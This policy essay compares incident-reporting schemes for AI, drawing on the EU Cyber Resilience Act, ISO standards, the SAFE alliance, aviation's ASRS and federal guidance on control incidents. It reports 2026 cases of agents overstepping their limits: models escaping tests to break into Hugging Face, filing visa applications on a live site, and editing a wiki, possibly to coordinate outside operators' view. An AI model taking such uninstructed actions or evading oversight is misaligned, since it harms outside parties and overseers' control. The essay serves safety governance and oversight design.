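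The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 made the practice compulsory for nearly every product sold in the EU that contains software. From December 2027, manufacturers must have a policy on coordinated disclosure and an address where people can report flaws. Legislators added a duty that was in neither the center's policy nor the ISO standard. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same and the final report is due a month later.

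The report goes to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which forwards it to its counterparts wherever the product is available. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, normally receives a copy at once. In 2023, more than fifty security specialists warned in an open letter that such reporting would give governments a store of unrepaired flaws that spies or thieves might want. Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but let the receiving team delay forwarding a report in exceptional cases. Manufacturers can therefore no longer decide when to tell the state about an attack, though researchers have no new duty to report.

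The reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and ENISA's online platform opened the same day, but preparations ran late. ENISA published the list of national teams only a week earlier, according to *ENISA Published the List of Coordinating CSIRTs for All 27 Member States* (2026) on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. A manufacturer that picks the wrong team may have to file again. ENISA published the platform's address the day before the launch. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, notes that the first version was only in English and that companies had to type each notification into a web form because their software could not submit it automatically. ENISA upgraded the platform on October 20. These problems are ordinary for a new government website, and three months are too few to tell whether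 the reports have made products safer.

ENISA's postponement of voluntary reporting matters more for AI. The Act also allows voluntary reports of incidents, threats and near misses, but the platform does not accept them yet, and cyberresilienceact.eu reports that ENISA has set no date for them. ENISA had a legal deadline to meet, so it built the compulsory part first. If an AI law combined a duty to report serious events with a voluntary channel for near misses, the voluntary channel could easily be delayed too.

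The Act's wording is also an awkward fit for the AI incidents of 2026. A flaw counts as actively exploited when a "malicious actor" has used it, and lawyers could dispute whether an agent that escaped from a test qualifies.

Twenty-six years passed between the center's 45-day policy and the European reporting duty. The wait helped the committee, because by 2014 researchers and vendors had handled thousands of flaws and it could write down what had worked. Laws on AI incidents already exist, but companies have barely begun to exchange reports, so SC 42 has to guess more than the earlier committee did. The precedent therefore supports writing a standard before a law more than it supports writing one before there is established practice.

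### How a law takes in a standard

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, divide governance into five layers: laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools, and certification. They chose incident reporting as a test case because most jurisdictions had no legal duties, agreed categories, procedures or certificates for it. A standard would fill only one of these layers, and its effect depends on how a law connects to it.

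The simplest way to connect a standard to a law is for the law to cite it by name. In the Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020, the US Congress told NIST to write guidelines on vulnerability disclosure for federal agencies and their contractors, and to align them with ISO/IEC 29147 "or any successor standard". Covering later editions keeps a law from going out of date when the standards committee makes revisions, but it also means that a private committee can change what the law requires without a vote in any legislature.

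The European Commission creates a presumption of compliance by asking the European standards bodies to write a standard for a particular law, or to adopt an international one, and then citing it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard counts as complying with the requirements it covers unless an authority shows otherwise. Companies may still comply in other ways. This gives them more legal certainty than the AI Act's code of practice. The logging standard is already in this process, since iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists a European edition for June 2027.

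The incident standard could support a presumption of conformity with only some of the AI Act's reporting duties. The Act allows the presumption for the duties of general-purpose model providers, including the duty to report serious incidents, but not for the chapter that contains the reporting duty for high-risk systems. The standard also sets no deadline or threshold for reporting, so following it could show at most that a report was complete.

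Legislators can also copy a standard's terms into the law, as they did with coordinated disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act. They then control the wording and can make it fit the rest of the statute. But the law does not change when the standard is later improved, and lobbyists can ask for changes to the copied terms as easily as to any other part of the law.

Referring to ISO/IEC 25870 seems the best way to use it, because a regulator could ask for reports in its format while keeping its own threshold and deadline. California's Office of Emergency Services could probably do this without new legislation, since it already designs the channel developers report through. It would be riskier for a legislature to copy the draft's broad definition of an incident into a legal duty to report, because companies would then have to report every event that could have caused harm.

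### Slow committees

The usual complaint about standards committees is that they are slow. If SC 42 meets its target, the standard will appear nearly five years after the OECD's expert group first met and fifteen months after the Hugging Face break-in. By then, California, New York and Illinois will have had reporting laws in force for most of 2027, each with its own forms and practices. The delay is partly built in because consensus takes time, and ISO's definition of a standard, which NIST (2026) quotes, requires a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body".

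Supporters can reply that nobody has to wait for the standard. The OECD's 29 fields are public, and because the ISO group wants to stay compatible with them, a regulator that adopts them now should not have to discard its records later. NIST's Zero Drafts project also prepares first drafts for standards bodies' committees to work from.

ISO and the IEC have a faster route for industry texts, which lets approved organisations submit a finished public specification straight to a ballot without the earlier committee stages. A body within the Linux Foundation is approved to use this route, and did so for SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, which became ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021. The Linux Foundation could try the same with SAFE, or at least with its definitions and list of evidence. But countries outside the drafting group can change a text during the committee stages,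 and the faster route leaves them little more than a vote for or against, with comments. Legislators who later referred to the resulting standard would be adopting an industry text, even though it carried ISO's name.

### Access and representation

ISO and its members sell most of their standards, often for more than a hundred dollars a copy, while the OECD framework is free to download. If the ISO version replaces it in law, a volunteer database or a small company might have to buy the text to find out what its report should contain.

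This problem has partial remedies. ISO made the first edition of the vulnerability standard free in 2016. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that European standards which give a presumption of compliance are part of EU law, and that the public interest in reading them outweighed the standards bodies' reasons for withholding them. The case concerned particular toy-safety standards, so it did not make every standard free. It would be simpler for SC 42 to publish the table of fields for free and sell the rest.

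Unequal representation is harder to fix. Each country has one vote, so Kenya formally has as much say as the United States, and far more than it has over SAFE or a California statute. But the experts who attend the meetings set the wording, and their employers usually pay for their time. A large technology company can send people to every meeting for two years, which a charity that records AI harms or a standards body in a poor country usually cannot do. Many countries take part only as observers.

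The OECD's earlier process compensates for some of this. More than sixty experts took part, and the OECD consulted trade unions, businesses and civil society groups. But only 44 countries, fewer than a quarter of the world's total, approved the result. Gabriel Accascina worries that early members will set the vocabulary for everyone else. His concern applies to a formal standard too, though a formal standard at least comes with a right to vote against it.

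### The wrong fields

The most serious objection is that the committee may fix the form before anyone knows which data help to prevent incidents. The OECD's drafters chose their first ten fields because existing forms already had them. The choice therefore reflects what people usually ask, and partly what the OECD usually asks, since three of the four sources were its own. None of the four came from a scheme in which developers send each other the records of their own agents.

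The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the gap. A report in the OECD format could record that an AI system directly caused economic harm, that it acted without a human in the loop, and that the business function was research and development. It could also record that the model was involved and explain how in a short answer with a character limit. The form has no separate fields for the agent's permissions, its tools, the state of the test network or the alerts that staff missed. The submitter could attach these details as supporting material, but nobody can count or compare attachments. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers may want more information about causes and remedies from people with privileged access.

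*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) draws on eight years of running the AI Incident Database, where each of 6,173 reports prompted a discussion about how to classify it. McGregor advises people to name the type of incident they mean, such as security, safety or misuse, because "AI" alone covers too much. A single form for all these types may serve none of them especially well. Yet McGregor also lists common data fields as work for NIST, so the same experience can support a standard as long as it is small.

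Supporters can fairly reply that Garris describes the draft as a "minimally sufficient set" of fields that complements other forms, and that it has a category for analysing the incident, which the OECD's list lacked. Each industry can add its own fields, and ISO reviews its standards at least every five years. Fields such as the date, the system's version and the type of harm will probably be useful. Fields about causes might turn out to be useless, so the committee could leave most of them optional until SAFE or a similar exchange has collected enough reports to show which ones investigators use.

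## Whether companies will report candidly without legal protection

SAFE can show which details matter only if its members report them honestly, and the draft gives them no legal protection for doing so. Axios reports that the alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of sharing threat intelligence. TinyFish thinks this will fail. Members have to preserve their logs so that others can learn from them, but a plaintiff's lawyer can demand the same logs in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. TinyFish expects that, until someone solves this, companies will withhold information, which it describes as "rational actors to behave rationally".

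A company can file reports and still withhold information, either by making them accurate but too vague to help anyone or by keeping fewer records in the first place. Wei and Heim warn that firms sometimes keep fewer records when they fear litigation, which would defeat the purpose of SAFE's long list of evidence.

Both sides cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for American aviation. The Linux Foundation presents it as proof that an industry can learn from voluntary reports, while TinyFish lists the ASRS protections that SAFE lacks.

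### How the aviation scheme works

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot who wants public institutions involved in SAFE, once used the ASRS. Accascina recalls in CircleID flying into the corner of the controlled airspace around a major Californian airport because another radio call had drowned out the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". The mistake had no consequences, but the same misunderstanding could have caused a collision on a busier day.

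The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licences. Its guidance on the scheme, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), and an older account, Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), explain what happens to a report like Accascina's:

1. The reporter sends NASA a form with a detachable strip for his or her name and contact details.
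2. NASA's staff first look for crimes and accidents. They pass crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. The FAA hears about both, and the names stay on these reports.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to fill gaps. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, keeping no copy. It then deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or the people named in the report.
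5. NASA stores the de-identified report in a database, warns the FAA about urgent hazards, and publishes its findings.

Eisenbraun gives the example of a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night who had clearance to descend to 3,500 feet, then learned that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800. NASA had already received a similar report, and it alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures.

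Reporters get two separate protections. A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. The FAA may still learn of a violation in another way, for example from a controller who saw the aircraft stray. It can then investigate and record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
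- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have noticed it.

This waiver is in an FAA circular that the FAA says does not have the force of law, though TinyFish calls the waiver statutory. Only the ban on using the reports is in a binding regulation. An American agency could therefore waive its own fines for AI developers without waiting for Congress, and could withdraw the waiver just as easily.

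The ASRS has received more than two million reports, according to Wei and Heim, and the FAA knows of no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

### When the regulator collected the reports itself

The FAA tried to run such a scheme twice before NASA took over. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA collected reports of near misses between aircraft, at first with a promise of immunity. It withdrew the promise after about a year, and so few reports then came in that it abandoned the programme. Many pilots and controllers also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out some of their data.

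The second attempt followed an airliner crash in Virginia that killed 92 people in December 1974. The FAA opened a new programme the next April and again offered to waive discipline, but most aviation organisations opposed it because they did not trust the FAA. In August the FAA signed an agreement for NASA to receive and analyse the reports. The FAA explains in its circular that NASA could guarantee anonymity and so increase the flow of information.

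NASA's version started in April 1976. John Leyden, the president of the air traffic controllers' union, later told Congress that the number of reports had risen about tenfold. The designers had expected 2,000 a year and got more than 5,000. Leyden was defending the scheme against cuts at the time, and NASA's arrival wasn't the only change. The big aviation organisations now recommended the scheme to their members, after the FAA had agreed to keep the names of airlines and the models of aircraft out of the database. The tenfold rise is therefore weak evidence of how much NASA itself mattered. But the waiver cannot explain the rise by itself either, because the FAA had offered one in 1975 too.

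In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to end the waiver and keep only the anonymity. He argued that reporters no longer needed both, since NASA had shown that it could protect their names. In 1976 and 1977 the waiver had stopped 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while the FAA had completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. Defenders of the waiver replied that only about 3% of the reports concerned anything the FAA might have punished.

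Under pressure from a House subcommittee, Bond settled for a narrower waiver. It would cover only the person who filed the report, instead of everyone involved as before, and only if that person had no earlier violation. The FAA would also finish its investigations and could record a violation. Eisenbraun worried that some people would stop reporting under these terms. Today's terms are similar, and most of the two million reports arrived after Bond's change, so reporters evidently do not need blanket immunity.

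### Protection in other fields

European aviation law requires people to report safety events and protects them when they do. Regulation 376/2014 obliges pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report events that could endanger an aircraft, and adds a voluntary channel for everything else. Governments may not start proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they know about only because someone reported it, and employers may not punish staff for what they report. These protections, known as "just culture", do not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, or override national criminal law.

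*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026), a paper on reporting attacks against AI agents, cites the aviation regulation as evidence that a duty to report is compatible with leniency towards the reporter. It suggests something similar for the EU's AI Act. The regulation shows that legislators can write both into one law, but it is harder to tell how much more frankly European pilots report because of it.

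The US Congress protected hospitals' error reports in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, as an Institute of Medicine committee had recommended in 2000. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a specialised patient safety organisation, and plaintiffs then generally cannot obtain that analysis or use it in court. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, so an injured patient still has access to the basic evidence. Courts have disagreed about where the privilege ends. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court refused to protect incident reports that state law already required hospitals to keep. Courts could likewise refuse to protect any logs that a law requires AI developers to keep.

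In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law shielded their reports from discovery. Doctors have an obvious interest in giving that answer, and the survey measured what they intended to do rather than how often they reported. By 2019 more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, which suggests that many of them value the arrangement, though a large minority did not work with one.

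The American law closest to SAFE's purpose is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) explains that the act lets companies share information about cyber threats with the government and with one another. According to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapses*, the act protects them from liability, public-records requests and antitrust claims, and limits how regulators may use the information. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reauthorized through September 2026* adds that companies keep legal privilege over material they share.

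However, the law protects the act of sharing and does not stop customers from suing a company whose poor security let an attacker in. Congress also wrote the law with outside attackers in mind. A developer could probably rely on it to share the technical traces of an agent's attack, but it is less clear whether the law covers an account of why the developer's own test leaked.

Congress wrote the law to expire after ten years and has struggled to renew it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), the law expired on September 30, 2025, Congress revived it on November 12, and it lapsed again for several days after January 30, 2026. A stopgap now keeps it in force until December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended through 2035, as DiMolfetta reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing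 law through defense authorization* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

The first lapse of CISA 2015 accidentally tested the alliance's assumption that companies will report candidly without legal protection. Companies kept sharing threat information during those six weeks, though they had to reassess the risks, according to Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025). This supports the assumption a little, but six weeks is a short time, many companies probably expected Congress to restore the law, and most of what they share concerns attacks by other people.

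These laws and policies differ mainly in what they block:

| What the carve-out blocks | Examples | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator's penalties | The FAA's waiver; Regulation 376/2014 | Lawsuits by victims; prosecution for crimes |
| Use of the report in lawsuits | Patient-safety privilege | Lawsuits based on original records and witnesses |
| Public-records requests | The 2015 cybersecurity law; California's SB 53 | Use by the agency that holds the report, within whatever limits the law sets |
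| Competition-law claims | The 2015 cybersecurity law | Claims over price-fixing or dividing up markets |

SAFE's draft includes none of the four legal protections. Public-records requests pose little risk to a private exchange unless an agency obtains a copy of a report, but competition law could matter because the exchange's members compete with one another.

The aviation scheme gives less protection than people often think. In its circular, the FAA promises only that it will not impose a civil penalty, which is a fine paid to the government, so an injured passenger can still sue. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, compares eleven reporting systems and lists a broader "civil liability shield" for people who report to the ASRS. In the same comparison, the CERT Coordination Center, which takes reports of software flaws, offers no liability protection.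 This also supports the alliance's case, although people who report to the center have usually found a flaw in someone else's product.

### Who should hold the reports

Wei and Heim's study is the broadest comparison of reporting schemes made with AI in mind. They chose nine industries with well-established reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They drew up a list of seven design choices from the literature on reporting in those industries and on AI governance, then selected reporting systems from each industry and classified them by those choices.

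Regulators usually run mandatory reporting schemes because they can act on the reports. Agencies without regulatory powers tend to run schemes meant for learning, and companies and their employees may be more willing to trust agencies that cannot punish them. A regulator can also have a reason not to ask for reports, since a long list of incidents may suggest that it has done its job badly.

In rail, a trusted custodian was not enough to secure wide participation. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a close copy of the ASRS and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of some 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. One likely reason is that a railway worker can use the scheme only if their employer has joined, whereas a pilot can write to NASA without asking an employer. Like the rail scheme, SAFE depends on companies signing up.

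The study cannot show how much the custodian matters. Wei and Heim chose only American cases, from industries where reporting was already established, and did not measure whether reports became more frequent or more candid under one kind of custodian than another. They exclude security incidents in which an outsider compromises an AI system, but the 2026 escapes fall within their scope because the AI systems harmed outsiders. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model will transfer easily, because AI developers compete more fiercely over technical secrets than airlines do and have almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

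### One near miss under both schemes

Suppose a developer is testing an agent's hacking skills on a sealed network. The agent finds a badly configured proxy server, reaches the internet through it, and writes code to break into a logistics company's computers. The proxy happens to time out before the agent can send the code. An engineer discovers what happened the next morning, and the logistics company never notices anything.

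If SAFE's final threshold covers this near miss, the developer preserves the prompts, tool calls and traces and sends a confidential report within four business days. SAFE's reviewers, some of whom may work for competitors, examine the model, the test network and the people in charge. The developer may also have to publish preliminary findings within 30 days, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

In an aviation-style scheme, the developer would send its report within ten days to a public body that could not fine anyone. That body would check for crimes and actual harm, question the engineer, remove the names and publish a warning about proxies.

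Now suppose that two months later the same model escapes through a similar gap and damages a hospital's records, and the hospital sues. The two schemes leave the developer exposed in different ways:

| Who might use the report | SAFE as drafted | Aviation-style scheme |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator | Can use its ordinary powers to demand the report and penalise any violation | Cannot use the report; if it learns of the near miss elsewhere, it can record a violation but waives the fine if the developer meets the conditions |
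| The hospital's lawyers | Can seek the report, the logs and SAFE's analysis | Cannot get the developer's name from the custodian, but can seek the developer's own copy and its logs |
| A competitor | May learn technical details by taking part in the review | Sees only the de-identified version |
| A journalist | Can read any public findings | Can read the warning, without the developer's name |

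The developer's biggest problem is a possible lawsuit from the hospital, and the aviation scheme does not remove that risk. A report on the first escape would be strong evidence that the developer knew about the weakness before the second, so its lawyers might advise against filing even if every regulator had promised leniency. Protection like the patient-safety privilege would help more, because it would keep the report out of court while leaving the original logs available to the hospital.

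De-identification would also work less well than it does for pilots. Thousands of people fly the same kind of aircraft, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and a competitor might recognise one of them from the design of the test. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend replacing narrative text with categories broad enough that each contains several reports. They also warn that someone could submit crafted reports and combine them with the published totals to work out details of a competitor's incident. But broad categories would lose much of the kind of detail that NASA's analysts telephone pilots to get. The aviation organisations had NASA delete aircraft models from its database. If an AI exchange deleted the names of AI models, other companies using the same model would not know that a warning concerned them.

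### The case against immunity

Justin Philip Flores pointed out in the comments on Accascina's essay that nobody can watch an AI laboratory the way controllers watch aircraft, and this counts against a waiver. Air Facts Journal explains that the FAA does not see a pilot's ASRS report but usually has other information about the incident, so the waiver makes filing a report worthwhile. A developer that expects its silence to go unnoticed has almost no reason to report, even if the government offers to waive the fine.

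This objection is strong against waiving penalties but weaker against confidentiality or privilege, which reduce the risk a company takes by reporting. It also weakens as outsiders get better at detecting failures. Hugging Face noticed its intruder before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Audits, whistleblowers and better tracing of agents all raise the chance of discovery, and a safe harbour is more useful to a company that expects to be discovered. Mandatory oversight and voluntary reporting would therefore support each other.

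Flores also doubts that lawmakers could persuade voters to grant AI companies immunity after the summer's escapes.

Another objection is that a company, unlike a frightened pilot, has lawyers who can file a report on every doubtful event as insurance, much as Bond's airline told its pilots to do. The FAA's conditions would also need to change. A pilot with one recorded violation loses the waiver for five years. Under that rule, a developer that runs thousands of agents might lose its protection within weeks, but a looser rule could let it repeat the same mistake.

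But aviation has a precedent for companies. In March 1990 the FAA announced that it would forgo fines against airlines that disclosed their own violations, according to Prentice's *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* (1999). The policy survives in the FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020), which requires the company to detect the violation, disclose it and promptly correct it so that it does not recur. A related programme for airlines' employees had more than 900 active agreements and brought in over 100,000 reports a year, according to AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023). These disclosures go to the regulator or involve it directly, so companies will sometimes report to a body that can punish them. Airlines differ from developers, however, because FAA inspectors can examine an airline's records, which gives the airline a reason to disclose violations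 first.

The people an AI system harms have the most to lose from immunity, because lawsuits compensate them and can reveal hidden facts. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to hide product defects from the public, and a broad privilege would give AI developers another way to do so.

Exposure can also make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly by deterring unsafe practices. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report these breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in the states that closed this loophole. A badly drafted safe harbour could create a similar one.

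### Limits on a safe harbour

Supporters of legal protection mostly accept that it needs limits. Gailmard and colleagues would shield AI companies from punitive enforcement if they report promptly and openly, except in cases of wilful negligence or misconduct. They would require companies to report a narrow set of severe events and leave other reporting voluntary. Companies that report could also receive benefits such as pooled industry data or technical support. A company whose failures nobody else can see might value these benefits more than a waived fine.

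An AI law could limit the protection further. Like the patient-safety privilege, it could protect the report and the analysis but not the original logs, so that a victim could still prove what happened. It could also protect the company only if it fixes the problem, as the FAA's policy on airlines does.

A law could also follow the ASRS in protecting reports of near misses but not of actual harm. Under that rule, OpenAI would have risked no fine by reporting the forbidden internet access that one of its teams saw in May, but would have had no protection for the break-in at Hugging Face. The White House's task force instead urged agencies in November to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, which are the cases where victims most need evidence and regulators most need their powers. Aviation's rule seems better, because a near miss leaves nobody to compensate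 and is much easier to hide.

GovAI wants governments to test safe harbours before relying on them. Reports made during a trial would have to stay protected after it ended, because a developer could be sued over a near miss several years after reporting it. Congress wrote the 2015 cybersecurity law to keep protecting information that companies had shared before it expired.

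## Which near misses should be reported, and to whom

A law protecting near-miss reports would need to define near misses in a way that developers could apply to their own logs. This is easier in aviation, where the distance between two aircraft that pass too close can be measured. AI developers have no such measure, and they spend much of their time trying to make their models fail.

Near misses are still worth collecting because they happen more often than accidents and many have the same causes. Hoefer points out that a large collection would also show which safeguards catch failures, and which events look alarming in a test but rarely lead to harm. Developers now have little basis for telling those events from more dangerous ones.

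### Tests that provoke failures

Testers find out what a model can do by asking it for help making a poison, tempting it to lie, or telling it to break into a practice network. A good test often produces a record that looks like a near miss. If every such record counted as one, the developers who test most thoroughly would look the most dangerous, and most reports would describe tests that went as planned.

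California's law deals with part of this problem by exempting deception in a test designed to provoke it. A general exemption for tests would be a mistake, because the Hugging Face break-in began in a test of hacking ability. A better rule would exempt attacks on the test's intended targets, such as a practice server, but require a report if the agent attacks the surrounding network, even if it uses the same technique and fails.

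Near misses are also hard to count. An agent can attempt the same blocked action a thousand times in a minute, and a developer may be running hundreds of copies of that agent. There is no convention yet for deciding whether such a burst of attempts is one event or many.

A company also has to notice a near miss before it can report it. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models under test, because there is too much data for people to read (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). A company therefore knows mostly about the near misses its monitoring models flag. According to Johnson, many of the companies' researchers think that hundreds or even thousands of escapes like those of the summer may have occurred.

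### Control incidents and control near misses

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains the most careful definitions so far. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this voluntary guidance on October 16. Its ten practices range from technical controls to public disclosure and are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

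In a control incident, an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that keep people in charge. The limits can be implicit, so going onto government websites can count even if nobody told the agent to stay off them. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

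The federal agencies' definition puts a near miss one step further from harm than the OECD's does. If an agent escapes its test environment and does nothing else, the OECD would call that a near miss because nobody was harmed, while the agencies would call it an incident because a control failed. Adding up near misses from companies that use different definitions would therefore mix different kinds of events.

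The agencies define a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a system or information. The Hugging Face break-in was both. But an agent that, without permission, moves machinery, writes to strangers or spends money can cause a control incident without attacking any computer. Conversely, an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions counts as acting on instructions.

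That distinction is sound because the two problems need different fixes. But it is hard to apply in early reports because it depends on knowing the cause. Hugging Face, for example, could not have known at first whether someone had told its intruder to attack. SAFE avoids this difficulty by making intent irrelevant.

The word "significant" is harder to apply. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions an agent that bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check prices. The agencies include unauthorised financial transactions among their examples of control incidents, but few people would want such a small purchase reported to the federal government. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own severity scores for incidents and near misses, and they list severity scores as an area for future work. Until common scores exist,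 two companies can both follow the guidance and report different events.

Even the agencies' descriptions of control incidents differ. In a press release four days later, the NSA (2026) described them as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that switches off its monitoring inside a sealed test would meet the guidance's definition, but arguably not the press release's.

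Hoefer reports that the guidance provides channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with all three agencies. None of them regulates AI developers, so a company has less to fear from them than from a state attorney general. NIST could use the reports fairly directly. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work. The NSA is a less natural recipient, because a near miss can involve an unrepaired software flaw, which an intelligence agency might exploit. Security specialists raised the same worry about the EU's reporting rules for software flaws. A voluntary channel at least lets a company withhold details of such a flaw until the vendor has fixed it.

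### Four events under three texts

Three events from 2026, and a fourth that is probably routine in AI laboratories, show how far the texts differ:

- OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.
- Anthropic's test model filed its 20 visa applications on a live government site across May and August, after its practice form failed to load.
- OpenAI's agents edited a public wiki.
- An agent in a sealed test tries to reach the open internet, and the network blocks it.

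| Event | SAFE's draft | Federal guidance | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Reportable, as unauthorised access to someone else's system | Control incident, and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to state officials |
| Visa applications | Arguable | Control incident | Almost certainly not reportable |
| Wiki edits | Probably not reportable, unless they count as a near miss | Control incident, if the edits were significant and outside the task | Not reportable, unless they helped to deceive OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe |
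| Failed probe | Depends on a near-miss threshold that the drafters have not settled | Near miss, if there was a foreseeable risk of success | Not reportable |

The visa applications may not count as unauthorised access, which is the closest item on Axios' list of what SAFE's members would report. Anthropic's model used a form that the State Department offers to the public, so a lawyer could argue that it had the same access as anyone else. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. But the model submitted applications in May and again in August. If anyone had noticed the first ones in time, a report in May might have prevented the rest.

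The wiki edits are harder to judge because their seriousness depends on their purpose. Anyone can usually edit a public wiki, so an agent does not have to break in. A stray sentence from a test is a nuisance, but another editor can undo it. A note left for other agents would be more worrying, because agents could use such notes to coordinate where their operator is not looking. The federal agencies tell developers to find and restrict "unauthorized communication across internal and external systems", and a wiki page can carry such communication as well as a secret server can.

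Whether the failed probe matters depends on what stopped it. If the agent still had several controls to get past, the developer can just log the attempt. But other developers would want to know if it failed only because an engineer had closed the gap that morning. None of the three texts yet gives companies a reliable way to tell these cases apart.

### Levels in nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear regulators have had a common scale for rating how serious an event is since 1990. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, officials had no shared way to explain this to the public. France and Japan tried national scales. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency then convened experts who drew up the International Nuclear Event Scale. Countries tried it on power plants first and later extended it to other nuclear sites, transport and radiation sources. Dozens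 of countries use it, though it remains voluntary.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
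| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | A minor fault in a safety component, with ample protection left |

Events without safety significance fall below the scale, at level 0. The examples at levels 2 and 3 are near misses. At Vandellòs, a fire disabled several safety systems but released no radiation. At Forsmark, two of four backup generators failed to start after the reactor lost outside power. Raters assess an event separately on harm to people and the environment, radiation inside the plant, and how much of the plant's layered protection remained, and use the highest rating. Failures of protection alone can be rated no higher than level 3.

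The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale is mainly a public label, so it is a poor model for a scheme in which levels determine duties. A rating triggers very little. Participating countries tell the IAEA about events at level 2 or above, and about lesser ones that attract international attention. Governments order evacuations without waiting for a rating, which is sensible because ratings change. Japan rated Fukushima at level 4 the day after the earthquake, at level 5 within a week and at level 7 a month later. A separate treaty from 1986 requires countries to warn one another of a serious release that may cross a border, and regulators exchange detailed lessons through a restricted reporting system.

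Aviation uses fewer levels and attaches stronger duties to them. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, an accident involves a death, a serious injury, major damage to an aircraft or a missing aircraft. A serious incident differs from an accident only in its result, and its circumstances must indicate that an accident was highly probable. Governments must investigate accidents and, for all but light aircraft, serious incidents. European law uses "occurrence" for any event that endangers an aircraft, or could if left uncorrected, and lists the types that staff must report.

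In July 2017, the pilots of an Air Canada flight to San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and descended to about 60 feet, over a line of waiting airliners, before climbing away. American investigators examined this near miss in depth although nobody was hurt. But by the time the airline's senior managers understood how serious it was, the cockpit voice recorder had recorded over its audio of the approach. A duty to preserve evidence is therefore of little use if it starts only once someone recognises that the event was serious.

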